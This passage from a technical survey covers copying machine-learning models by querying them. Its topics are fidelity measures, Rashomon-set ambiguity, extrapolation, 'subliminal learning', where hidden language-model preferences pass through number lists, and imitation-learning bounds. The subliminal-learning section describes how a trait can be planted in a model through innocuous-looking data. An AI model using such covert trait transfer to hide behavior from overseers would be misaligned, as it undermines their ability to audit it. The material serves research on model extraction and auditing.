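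Long training is also expensive for an outsider. Beyer and colleagues found that storing one answer per image and reusing it produced worse copies, because the copies overfitted the stored answers. Each new crop or blend of images therefore needs a new answer. Training for 9,600 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 12 billion queries, which would cost roughly $6 million at Google's 2016 minimum price.

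The benefit may not extend to every kind of model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that language models trained for a long time on a well-chosen teacher's outputs perform no better than models trained directly on the same amount of text. This comparison also measures performance rather than agreement with the teacher.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested whether much more data would close the gap. Using a set of about 6 million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, they trained targets on 60,000 images and copies on up to 20 times as many. As the copies received more data, agreement on training images and on test images converged to the same value, which was below 100%. This happened even when the copy was larger than the target.

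The difference between training and test agreement shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the size of the copy's training set divided by the target's. Increasing the copy's training set from the same size as the target's to 20 times that size would thus make the difference about 4.5 times smaller. More answers brought the copy's agreement with the target on new pictures closer to its agreement on queried ones, but the copy still disagreed with the target on some of both. This fits the view that training itself was the obstacle to a closer match.

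Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they did not tune the training settings, which were especially unsuitable for their small networks. They also trained for only 30 epochs, so their results provide little evidence about what longer training could achieve. But the results do show that a copier can't count on more queries alone to bring agreement to 100%.

### Many copies with the same fidelity

A fidelity figure describes one copy. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, asked how much the answers for individual people would change if the copier had ended up with another copy of similar quality. Such copies form a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform almost equally well. This is a looser version of the consistent set, since its members don't have to reproduce every recorded answer.

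Let $h_0$ be the copy, $S$ the set of alternatives and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the test inputs. The expression $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. *Discrepancy* is the highest rate at which any single alternative disagrees with the copy:

$$\delta=\max_{h\in S}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\big].$$

*Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one alternative disagrees with it:

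$$\alpha=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{h\in S}\ \mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)\big].$$

Suppose there are ten loan applicants and nine alternative models, and each model disagrees with the copy about exactly one applicant, a different one for each model. Discrepancy is then 10%, but ambiguity is 90%.

Baltz and colleagues trained one target model on each of several datasets and copied each model with two standard methods. Three of the tasks used census records to predict a person's income bracket, whether they had a job, and whether they had stayed in the same home for the past year. The researchers then made 5,000 variants of each copy at each of ten settings. In the table, the fidelity column covers all ten settings, and the other columns cover the three mildest.

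| Prediction | Fidelity to the target | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| Employment | About 94% or more | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Same home | Above 94% | 40–100% | Close to 0% |

Across the census tasks, 20% to 100% of people received conflicting answers from models that mostly agreed with the target more than 90% of the time. The same pattern appeared with a chest X-ray classifier, where fidelity stayed near 96% and discrepancy below 4.4%, while ambiguity ranged from about 30% to 74%.

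The high ambiguity figures are less alarming than they look, because ambiguity can only stay the same or rise as the set grows. A person counts as having conflicting answers if even one model among 5,000 gives a different answer. If each of $m$ variants differs from the copy on a random 0.1% of people, independently of the others, the expected ambiguity is $1-0.999^m$.

| Number of variants | Expected ambiguity |
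|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

In a large population, discrepancy would stay close to 0.1% throughout. The results for the "same home" task are similar, with ambiguity of up to 100% and almost no discrepancy. Discrepancy, like ambiguity, can rise with the number of models, but only if a new model is worse than all the earlier ones. An ambiguity figure should therefore be reported with the number of models, and two figures are comparable only if they come from sets of the same size.

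The researchers made the variants using *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Each neuron had a probability of between 1% and 10% of being switched off. This takes far less computation than training thousands of copies, but all the variants are damaged versions of one copy, whereas a copier who trained again would get a different one.

Baltz and colleagues regard their results as conservative, because dropout only produces variants close to a single copy. That is plausible for discrepancy, since separately trained copies may differ more from each other. But dropout could also overstate how much copies differ, because it may change answers near the decision boundary that trained copies would all get right, and these changes add up over 5,000 variants. The retrained Fashion-MNIST models are more direct evidence of how much real copies vary, although there were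 only ten per setting.

The variants also differed in how equally they treated Black and white people, especially on the income and employment tasks, so an auditor who checked only one variant could misjudge the target's fairness.

### What a fidelity test should report

There is no standard way to report these results. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that fidelity studies have shown that copies diverge from their originals but have not produced a general rule for what developers should disclose.

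Agreement figures are more useful with a baseline, because accurate models often agree even when neither is a copy of the other. Stanton and colleagues trained a second network of the same kind as the target, copied it in the same way, and measured how often this unrelated copy agreed with the target. If it agrees as often as the real copy does, the real copy's fidelity comes from general competence at the task. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the unrelated copies often agreed with the target nearly as much as its own copies did.

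*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses a simpler baseline, a control network that never saw the target's answers. The control had the target's architecture and starting weights and learned from the correct labels, with the examples in a different order. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the copies disagreed with the target on 15.1% of test images, which is about 85% fidelity. The control disagreed on 15.3%, so its fidelity was almost as high.

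The target had labeled 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its answers to those images gave the copies little information beyond the correct labels. The researchers then trained a new target on randomly altered images. This target labeled only 84% of its training images correctly, and its answers contained more information about how it differed from the correct labels. Copies disagreed with the new target on 13.6% of test images, while controls disagreed with it on 19.6%. The copies' disagreement rate was about 31% lower than the controls', compared with about 1% lower for the first target.

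Most of the new agreement was on the target's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a danger because a copy can inherit harmful errors, but an auditor would want the copy to reproduce those errors. Testers can address both concerns by reporting agreement separately for inputs the target gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

Comparing labels also misses differences in confidence. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that a copy can make the same decisions as its teacher while assigning quite different probabilities. A bank that lends only above 90% confidence would treat some applicants differently depending on which model it used. If the target returns scores, a test can compare those too.

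The report should also name each distribution on which the tester measured fidelity. Held-back queries show how well the copy matches the original on more inputs from the same source. Data from the copy's intended use show whether it still matches there. For models with a few numerical inputs, uniformly sampled inputs are a good further check. For image classifiers, pictures from other named sources are likely to be more informative. Each fidelity figure needs its own baseline, because unrelated models may also agree on noise.

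Oksuz and colleagues also recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, because a single final fidelity score doesn't show whether a method needed a thousand queries or a million, or whether fidelity had stopped improving. They want testers to define what counts as a query, since a service may evaluate its model many times to produce one explanation.

Finally, a tester can list the inputs on which the models disagreed. With 10,000 uniform test inputs, a surrogate that missed the island in the unit square would be wrong on only about 25, but the tester would see that they all lie in the same small square.

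## What fills the gaps between queries

A trained surrogate returns an answer for every input, including those nobody queried. Where models that fit the queried answers disagree, the surrogate's inductive bias determines its answer. That answer may still match the target's if the same bias shaped both models, so a copier needs to know where the bias comes from.

Between closely spaced queries, the main biases favor simple functions. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) cites two such biases. When a straight boundary can separate the labels, training tends towards the one with the widest margin on both sides. If the highest "no" on a line of inputs is at 0.40 and the lowest "yes" is at 0.46, this bias puts the boundary at 0.43. Networks also tend to fit broad patterns before fine detail, which favors the plain diagonal rule in the unit square when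 no query has hit the island.

### Far from the data

A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Along any straight line away from the data, the input eventually enters a last piece, where the score changes at a constant rate. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that wide trained networks with one hidden layer approach this straight-line behavior quickly. A network trained on points from a parabola follows the curve between them and continues almost straight beyond them.

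A score that keeps changing at a constant rate eventually becomes very large or very negative, and a classifier converts such scores into near-certain predictions. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that ReLU classifiers become almost 100% confident far from the data in almost every direction.

A small example shows how two models can agree on all the data and still be confident of opposite answers elsewhere. Suppose the target and the surrogate both compute

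$$s(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

and return "yes" when the score is positive. The copier queries only inputs between 0 and 2. The second neuron outputs zero there, so the score is $x$ whatever the value of $a$. Changing $a$ doesn't affect the training error either, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Suppose this is 1 in the target and −2 in the surrogate.

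| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 198 |
| Surrogate's score | 1 | 2 | 0 | −6 | −96 |

The models agree exactly throughout the sampled region but give opposite labels to every input above 4. If the logistic function is used to convert scores to probabilities, both models assign "yes" a probability of 88% at 2. At 10, the target assigns "yes" more than 99.99%, while the surrogate assigns "no" 99.75%.

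If the surrogate had started with the target's value of $a$, and the developer had also had no training data above 2, the surrogate would have matched the target everywhere. Many training methods also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would pull $a$ towards zero in both models and make them more alike.

Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks can extrapolate correctly when the function they are learning is linear and the training data extend in every direction. To rely on this, a copier would again have to know the target's form. These results matter most for inputs such as incomes, which can fall far outside the queried range. Pixel values have fixed limits, so an unusual image may not be far enough from the queries for the last linear piece to matter.

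### Architecture and training method

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped how networks label the space between training images. They took the plane through three images and colored each point by the label a network gave it. Points near an image look like that image, and points further away are unnatural blends. After training on the same data, networks with different architectures produced visibly different maps, while repeated runs of one architecture produced similar maps, especially when the network was wide.

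Lei and colleagues measured how much repeated runs differ. They trained each of three image classifiers ten times with different random seeds and estimated the chance that two runs $\theta$ and $\theta'$ label an input differently:

$$\Pr_{x,\theta,\theta'}\big[f_\theta(x)\neq f_{\theta'}(x)\big].$$

The new inputs were 100,000 artificial images from generators trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The widest network's predictions varied least between runs. Longer training, more training data and ordinary crops and flips also reduced the variation, while wrong training labels increased it. Part of this pattern follows from accuracy alone, since all these changes affect accuracy and more accurate models have less room to disagree.

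The training method can matter as much as the architecture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. Architecture had a much smaller effect. However, the main comparison involved only two networks from the same family, so this result doesn't contradict the differences that Somepalli and colleagues saw between more varied designs.

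### Do robust networks resemble each other?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) suggested in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* that adversarial training makes networks much more alike. They found that ImageNet classifiers made robust this way had very similar internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes for an image before it chooses a label, even when their architectures differed. If the networks' answers were equally similar, a copier who knew only that the target was robust could train any robust network and expect it to behave like the target.

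Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* by comparing the networks' labels as well as their representations. As robustness increased on ImageNet, the representations became more similar by four measures, but the networks agreed less often on the labels of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, even the representations did not consistently become more similar.

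Robust networks are usually less accurate, which gives them more room to disagree, but this does not seem to fully explain their disagreement. Researchers replaced the last layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks, training the new layers in the same simple way for every network. The new networks were less accurate than the originals, yet most pairs agreed more often. The original last layers had apparently turned similar representations into different labels.

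Agreement did rise with robustness on one kind of unnatural input, an image altered until one network represented it almost exactly like a second image from another class. The altered image contains the features that this network relies on, so the rise in agreement suggests that robust networks respond to similar features. A copier can therefore use a robust surrogate to study which features a robust target uses, but the surrogate is still a poor guide to the label the target will return.

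### A trait carried by unrelated answers

The strongest evidence that a surrogate can pick up behavior nobody queried comes from models that share starting weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, a language model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second copy of the same model, trained only on those lists, acquired the same preference.

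They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start from weights $\theta_0$. The target takes one small gradient step to reduce its loss $L$ on some task, which moves its weights by $\Delta$. The surrogate then takes one small step to match the target's output on an input $u$, which can be anything at all. If $J$ records how that output responds to a small change in each weight, the target's output has changed by about $J\Delta$. With squared error and step size $\eta$, the surrogate moves by

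$$\delta=\eta\,J^\top J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The surrogate's step therefore never points away from the target's. Because $\Delta$ reduces $L$, a small enough step $\delta$ reduces it too, and the surrogate improves at a task it was never trained on, unless the output on $u$ didn't respond to $\Delta$ at all.

The guarantee can be weak. Suppose the model has two weights, $p$ and $q$, and its output on $u$ is $p-3q$. If the target's step is (0.2, 0.1), this output changes by −0.1, so the surrogate moves in proportion to (−0.1, 0.3). The surrogate's first weight moves in the opposite direction from the target's, but the dot product of the two steps is still positive, since $0.2\times(-0.1)+0.1\times0.3=0.01$.

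The proof fails if the models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between two unrelated networks, and a step that reduces this gap need not point towards $\Delta$.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier, and later papers repeated the experiment. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The target learns to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The surrogate sees only random noise and learns to match only the target's extra outputs.

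*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a surrogate with the target's starting weights read 75.16% of real digits correctly after training. A surrogate with different starting weights read 9.52% correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Training on noise worked better than training on real digit images, and the researchers suggest this is because noise exercises more of the network.

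The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) therefore tracks the surrogate throughout training, using three extra outputs and 100 random seeds. On 78% of steps, the direction that improved the match to the extra outputs also slightly improved digit reading. The overlap was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, but it was enough to bring average digit accuracy to 55.28%.

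The researchers then removed the part of each step that helped with digits. The surrogate matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.14%. Two surrogates can therefore fit the target's recorded answers equally well yet behave very differently on inputs that were never queried.

### Preferences in language models

In the language-model version by Li and colleagues, the target was a copy of the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B with a hidden preference for cats. The surrogate started as another copy of Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on lists of numbers the target had generated. When asked for its favorite animal, the surrogate named the cat in 91.1% of 2,000 responses, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

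The surrogate chose the cat less often, 34.3% of the time, when the target answered medical questions instead of continuing lists of random numbers. A copy trained on a model's medical answers might therefore pick up less of its unrelated behavior than one trained on its random numbers, though this comparison covers only one preference.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to a shift in the target's activations. An instruction to love cats shifts them in roughly one direction, which also slightly changes which numbers the target writes. A surrogate that learns to imitate those changes learns a similar shift, and with it the preference. In another model, the same direction affects number lists differently, so imitating the lists need not produce the preference. When an animal's direction couldn't change the original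 model's stated preference, the preference for that animal generally didn't transfer either.

Few of the numbers seem to matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the transfer depends on rare positions where targets with different preferences would write different tokens. Zhao and Zhong found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) that surrogates sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the target's.

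The effect also depends heavily on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on number lists from a target with a preference for wolves. Each training example began with a system prompt, a standing instruction, that identified the model as ChatGPT. One surrogate mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Testing only with the Qwen prompt would have missed the trait.

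Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it a by-product of LoRA. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

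### How much has to be shared

Several explanations of subliminal learning treat shared weights as essential. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a preference changes the numbers the target generates in an essentially random way, so only a surrogate with the same internal structure can recover the preference from those changes.

Tang and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They trained thousands of surrogates with many settings and counted those that favored the target's animal more strongly than every control surrogate did.

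| Shared by target and surrogate | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but without them the effect was usually very small. The second row is particularly relevant to copying. These models began with identical random weights, but the weights diverged during their original training, and most of the effect disappeared.

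Transfer between different models may occur partly because some of the signal is simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that preserved only how often the target used each number. In Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. Any surrogate can learn these frequencies, but it still has to connect them with the preference.

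When the surrogate had access to the target's probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a model with the target gave no consistent advantage. Those probabilities included the ones for animal names, so they at least partly revealed the target's preference.

### Why shared weights did not improve ordinary copies

These results seem to conflict with those of Stanton and colleagues, who found that giving a copy the target's random starting weights did not raise its fidelity on CIFAR-100. The experiments differ in how far the target had moved from the shared weights, how long the copy trained and what the researchers measured.

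The theorem applies near the shared weights, and a network trained from scratch ends up far from them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, varied this distance in the digit experiment by changing how fast the target learned. The surrogate's accuracy first rose, because a larger change in the target was easier to detect in its outputs, and then fell as the target moved too far from the shared weights. In the language-model experiments, "the same start" usually means the same fully trained model, and giving that model a preference changes it only slightly. Stanton and colleagues' target, by contrast, had to learn its entire task starting from the shared weights. A copy that started well along the path from those weights to the target's final weights matched the target almost perfectly on the training data.

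Long training adds to the problem. The calculation behind the theorem uses the network's responses at the starting weights, but these responses change as the surrogate's weights change, so later steps can lead it to a different solution from the target's. Kitkana and Arora trained their digit surrogates for 5 epochs, while Stanton and colleagues trained theirs for 300 by default.

The experiments also used very different standards of success. A surrogate that classifies 75% of digits correctly after training only on noise does far better than guessing, which gets 10%, but it would be a poor copy of a good digit classifier. A language model can adopt its target's favorite animal while differing from it on most other questions. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on every test image, and their copies had learned the task from the target's answers to real images, so the shared starting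 point could add little. It made the internal representations slightly more similar, but by less than the usual variation between runs.

Their test covered only ordinary images. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, sharing only the starting weights did not raise agreement on noise either, which suggests that, for networks trained from scratch, a shared start does not help on unfamiliar images.

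Zhang and Chen ran a test closer to ordinary copying, in which the target differed only slightly from the trained network the surrogate started from. That network could classify both digits and clothing. To make the target, they trained it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The surrogate then learned to match only the target's digit scores on digit images. In a network with four hidden neurons, the surrogate swapped the garments about 41% as often as the target. This share fell as the hidden layer grew, and it was about zero in two small convolutional networks. It was 95% in a simulated quantum network, in which every part affects every output. A shared start is therefore not enough for the surrogate to copy unqueried behavior if the queried answers barely respond to the part of the target that changed.

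### What the copier would need to know

A copier has the best chance of matching unqueried behavior when the target is a lightly modified public model and the copier knows which one, because it can then start from the same trained weights. Knowing how the developer modified the model and what system prompt it runs with also helps, since both can determine whether a trait transfers or shows up in a test. The queries must also produce answers that reflect the modification, but for some networks and behaviors the available answers may not reflect it.

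If the developer trained the target from scratch, its random starting weights are much less useful to the copier than its training data. With the data, the copier can see which parts of the input space the training examples constrained and direct queries there. On inputs outside both models' data, a copier who knows the architecture and training method can reproduce the general tendencies of such networks, but these may not determine the target's label.

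The copier can test whether the training method determines the label of an unqueried input by training several surrogates in the same way with different random seeds. If they disagree, the label depends on the seed, and knowing the method better won't help predict the target's label. Agreement is weaker evidence about the target's label, because the target may have learned something about such inputs from data the copier lacks.

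## Copying a sequence of decisions

When a model drives a car, each steering decision moves the car and so changes the next camera image, whereas a classifier's answer to one input has no effect on which input comes next. If a copy of the driving model makes a mistake, it can reach situations that the original never reached, and the copier has no answers from those situations.

Suppose a target model keeps a car in its lane, and a copier trains a surrogate on recordings of its camera images and steering. The target drives well, so nearly every image shows the car close to the centre of the lane. If the surrogate steers slightly too far left on a bend and the car drifts 30 cm, the next image is unlike any in the recordings. The surrogate's answer then depends on its inductive bias, and a poor answer moves the car further out. The target would have steered back, but it rarely had to, so the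 recordings contain few such corrections.

The surrogate has caused its own distribution shift. Testing it on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because those were also recorded while the target was driving.

Researchers call this kind of copying *imitation learning*, and call the target the *expert*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or *state*. *Behavior cloning* means training a policy only on recordings of the expert.

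### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Consider runs of $H$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. For the car, a step might cost 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the surrogate's average rate of disagreement with the target, measured in the states the target reaches. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ the target and $\hat\pi$ the surrogate, then

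$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon H^2.$$

The proof is short if the target always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the rate of disagreement at step $t$. Until its first mistake, the surrogate takes the same actions as the target and reaches the same states, so the probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. That leaves $H-t+1$ steps, including the mistake itself, and in the worst case each of them costs 1. The extra cost is therefore at most

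$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\ \le\ H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\ =\ \varepsilon H^2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=100$, the bound is 100, the same as failing at every step, so the surrogate can agree with the target 99% of the time on the recordings and still have no useful guarantee. If it makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step, it is out of its lane for an average of 37 steps if it never recovers, but only $\varepsilon H=1$ step if it recovers immediately.

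| $\varepsilon$ | $H$ | Bound $\varepsilon H^2$ | Average bad steps without recovery | Average bad steps with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the damage if the car can't recover, but only doubles it if the car recovers at once.

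Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that takes recovery into account. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the target takes over immediately afterwards. If the surrogate disagrees with the target at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states that *the surrogate* reaches, then

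$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon H.$$

To see why, suppose the surrogate drives the first $t$ steps and the target drives the rest. Raising $t$ by one gives the surrogate one more decision, which adds at most $u$, and only when the two models disagree. Going from $t=0$ to $t=H$ adds up $H$ such changes. If a mistake leads to at most five steps out of lane before the target brings the car back, $u$ is 5, and the surrogate in the example spends at most 5 more steps out of lane than the target. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

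Besides a target that recovers well, this bound requires the surrogate to agree with the target in the states the surrogate itself reaches. These include states where the car has drifted, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues collect the missing answers with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The copier records the target driving and trains a first surrogate on the recordings.
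2. The surrogate drives, and the copier records the states it reaches.
3. The copier asks the target what it would have done in each of those states.
4. The copier adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new surrogate on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the copier keeps the surrogate that performs best in a test.

When the surrogate drifts to the left, the target's answer for that state is to steer right, so the next surrogate learns the correction. The copier can also let the target take control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor surrogate doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never reach.

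One test of DAgger used a racing game with a track that floats in space. The target was a human player, and the surrogate was a simple linear model. Behavior cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the player's laps were all much alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, after 5 rounds of one lap each, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 rounds it never did.

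In a Super Mario game, the target was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned surrogate often got stuck directly in front of an obstacle, a position that never appeared in its data. DAgger's surrogates reached such positions, received the planner's answers there and learned to get free. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the surrogate read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. A mistake in this test changes only a small part of the next input. Behavior cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%.

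DAgger's guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one of the surrogates satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon_N H+\text{a constant},$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. If no model in the class can imitate the target in those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays high and more rounds won't help. The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which the simple models in these experiments had but neural networks generally lack. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the proof grows with $u^2H^2$. The experiments needed far fewer. A lap of the racing game involved about 1,000 decisions, and 15 rounds were enough.

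DAgger needs much more access than behavior cloning. The target has to answer new queries after every round, about states the surrogate reached, so a log of the target's past behavior isn't enough. Each query must include everything the target uses to decide. The Mario planner, for example, used the game's full internal state, so the screen image alone would not have sufficed. The copier also has to let bad surrogates act, which for a car means using a simulator or a safe track.

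### When plain copying is enough

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that behavior cloning can avoid the growth with $H$ without any of this extra access. Their result applies to training with the *log loss*, the sum of $-\log \hat\pi(a\mid s)$ over every recorded pair of state $s$ and action $a$. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so minimizing this loss makes the recorded runs as probable as possible under the surrogate.

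If the target doesn't act randomly, the average-case bound for classifiers still applies, with whole runs in place of single queries. For a target in a finite class $\Pi$ of policies, the number of recorded runs needed depends on $\ln|\Pi|$, the tolerated risk of failure and the share $\gamma$ of runs in which the surrogate may depart from the target's actions. It doesn't depend on the number of steps $H$ in a run. The earlier example now needs 69,600 runs instead of 69,600 queries, and the surrogate then follows the target exactly in at least 99% of runs. If the total loss in a run is at most $R$, the surrogate's average loss per run exceeds the target's by at most $\gamma R$.

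This is consistent with the quadratic bound, because longer runs contain more answers, which lowers the error per step. If the surrogate disagrees with the target in 1% of 100-step runs, and only once in each of those, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon H^2$ is 1. The new bound gives the same value when $R=100$.

The result requires that the class contain the target and that one policy apply at every step, since allowing a different rule at each step makes $\ln|\Pi|$ grow with $H$. The total penalty $R$ must also stay fixed as runs get longer. It does for a mathematics problem marked right or wrong once at the end, but not for a car penalized for every second out of its lane. For targets that act randomly, the general bound on the extra penalty shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of runs, as Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavior Cloning is Not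 All You Need*.

### When small errors grow exponentially

The argument also requires the surrogate to match the target's actions exactly, which is realistic for a choice between "left" and "right" but not for a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can come within about $1/n$ of a smooth function after $n$ samples and still almost never output its exact value. The surrogate then departs from the target at the first step, and the outcome depends on whether small errors shrink or grow over later steps.

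A simplified version of their argument shows how errors can grow. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of its lane, positive on the right and negative on the left, and let $a_t$ be the steering. Suppose the car moves according to

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\cdot 1.05\,x_t+a_t,$$

where $\xi$ is either 1 or −1. Without steering, a deviation grows by 5% per step, and if $\xi$ is −1 the car also swings to the other side each time. The target knows $\xi$ and cancels any deviation in one step. But in the recordings the car starts at the centre and stays there, so they never show a correction and the copier can't learn $\xi$.

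Suppose the surrogate steers in proportion to the deviation, with $a_t=kx_t$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $k+1.05$ if $\xi=1$ and by $k-1.05$ if $\xi=-1$. Choosing $k=-1.05$ removes the deviation in one step in the first case but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. No choice of $k$ makes the deviation shrink in both cases. The best compromise is not to steer at all, which lets a deviation of 1 cm grow to 1.3 m in 100 steps.

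The car in this example is unstable without steering. The main theorem is more surprising because it covers systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance, with a smooth target that also keeps them stable. In the family of systems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, the surrogate can get close to the target on the target's own states, with an error of about $\epsilon_n$ after $n$ runs. But for any learning method that returns a simple surrogate, there is a system in the family on which the extra cost of a run is at least proportional to

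$$1.05^H\,\epsilon_n$$

until it reaches a fixed limit. Over 100 steps the factor is about 130, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. A simple surrogate here is one that responds smoothly to the current state alone, and whose random variation, if any, doesn't depend on that state. For systems that are unstable without control, the factor becomes $2^H$ and applies to every kind of surrogate, provided the system has enough dimensions.

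In a simulation of one of the difficult stable systems, the surrogates' error fell on held-back recordings during training but rose when they controlled the system. Random control inputs did better than every trained surrogate, because the system settled by itself when nothing steered it consistently in the wrong direction.

Foster and colleagues and Simchowitz and colleagues reach different conclusions because they study different problems. The exponential result holds only when actions are continuous, the copier doesn't know how the system responds, and the recordings cover a narrow set of states. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that behavior cloning's error grows at most in proportion to $H$ if the recorded states are spread widely enough and the target keeps the system stable.

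### Remedies from robotics

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics avoid the exponential growth in error without repeated queries. In *action chunking*, the surrogate chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the system in between. This works if the system settles by itself after a disturbance, because the surrogate has fewer chances to react wrongly to its own errors. For other systems, the copier can add random noise to the target's actions during recording. The noise pushes the target slightly off course, so the recordings show how it recovers. This takes only one round of recording, but the copier has to be able to disturb the target while it acts.

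*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogates of human operators on robot tasks. It compared chunking with a *delayed* surrogate, which chooses one action at a time using the camera image from several steps earlier. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Action chunks | Delayed observation |
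|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, a set of 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
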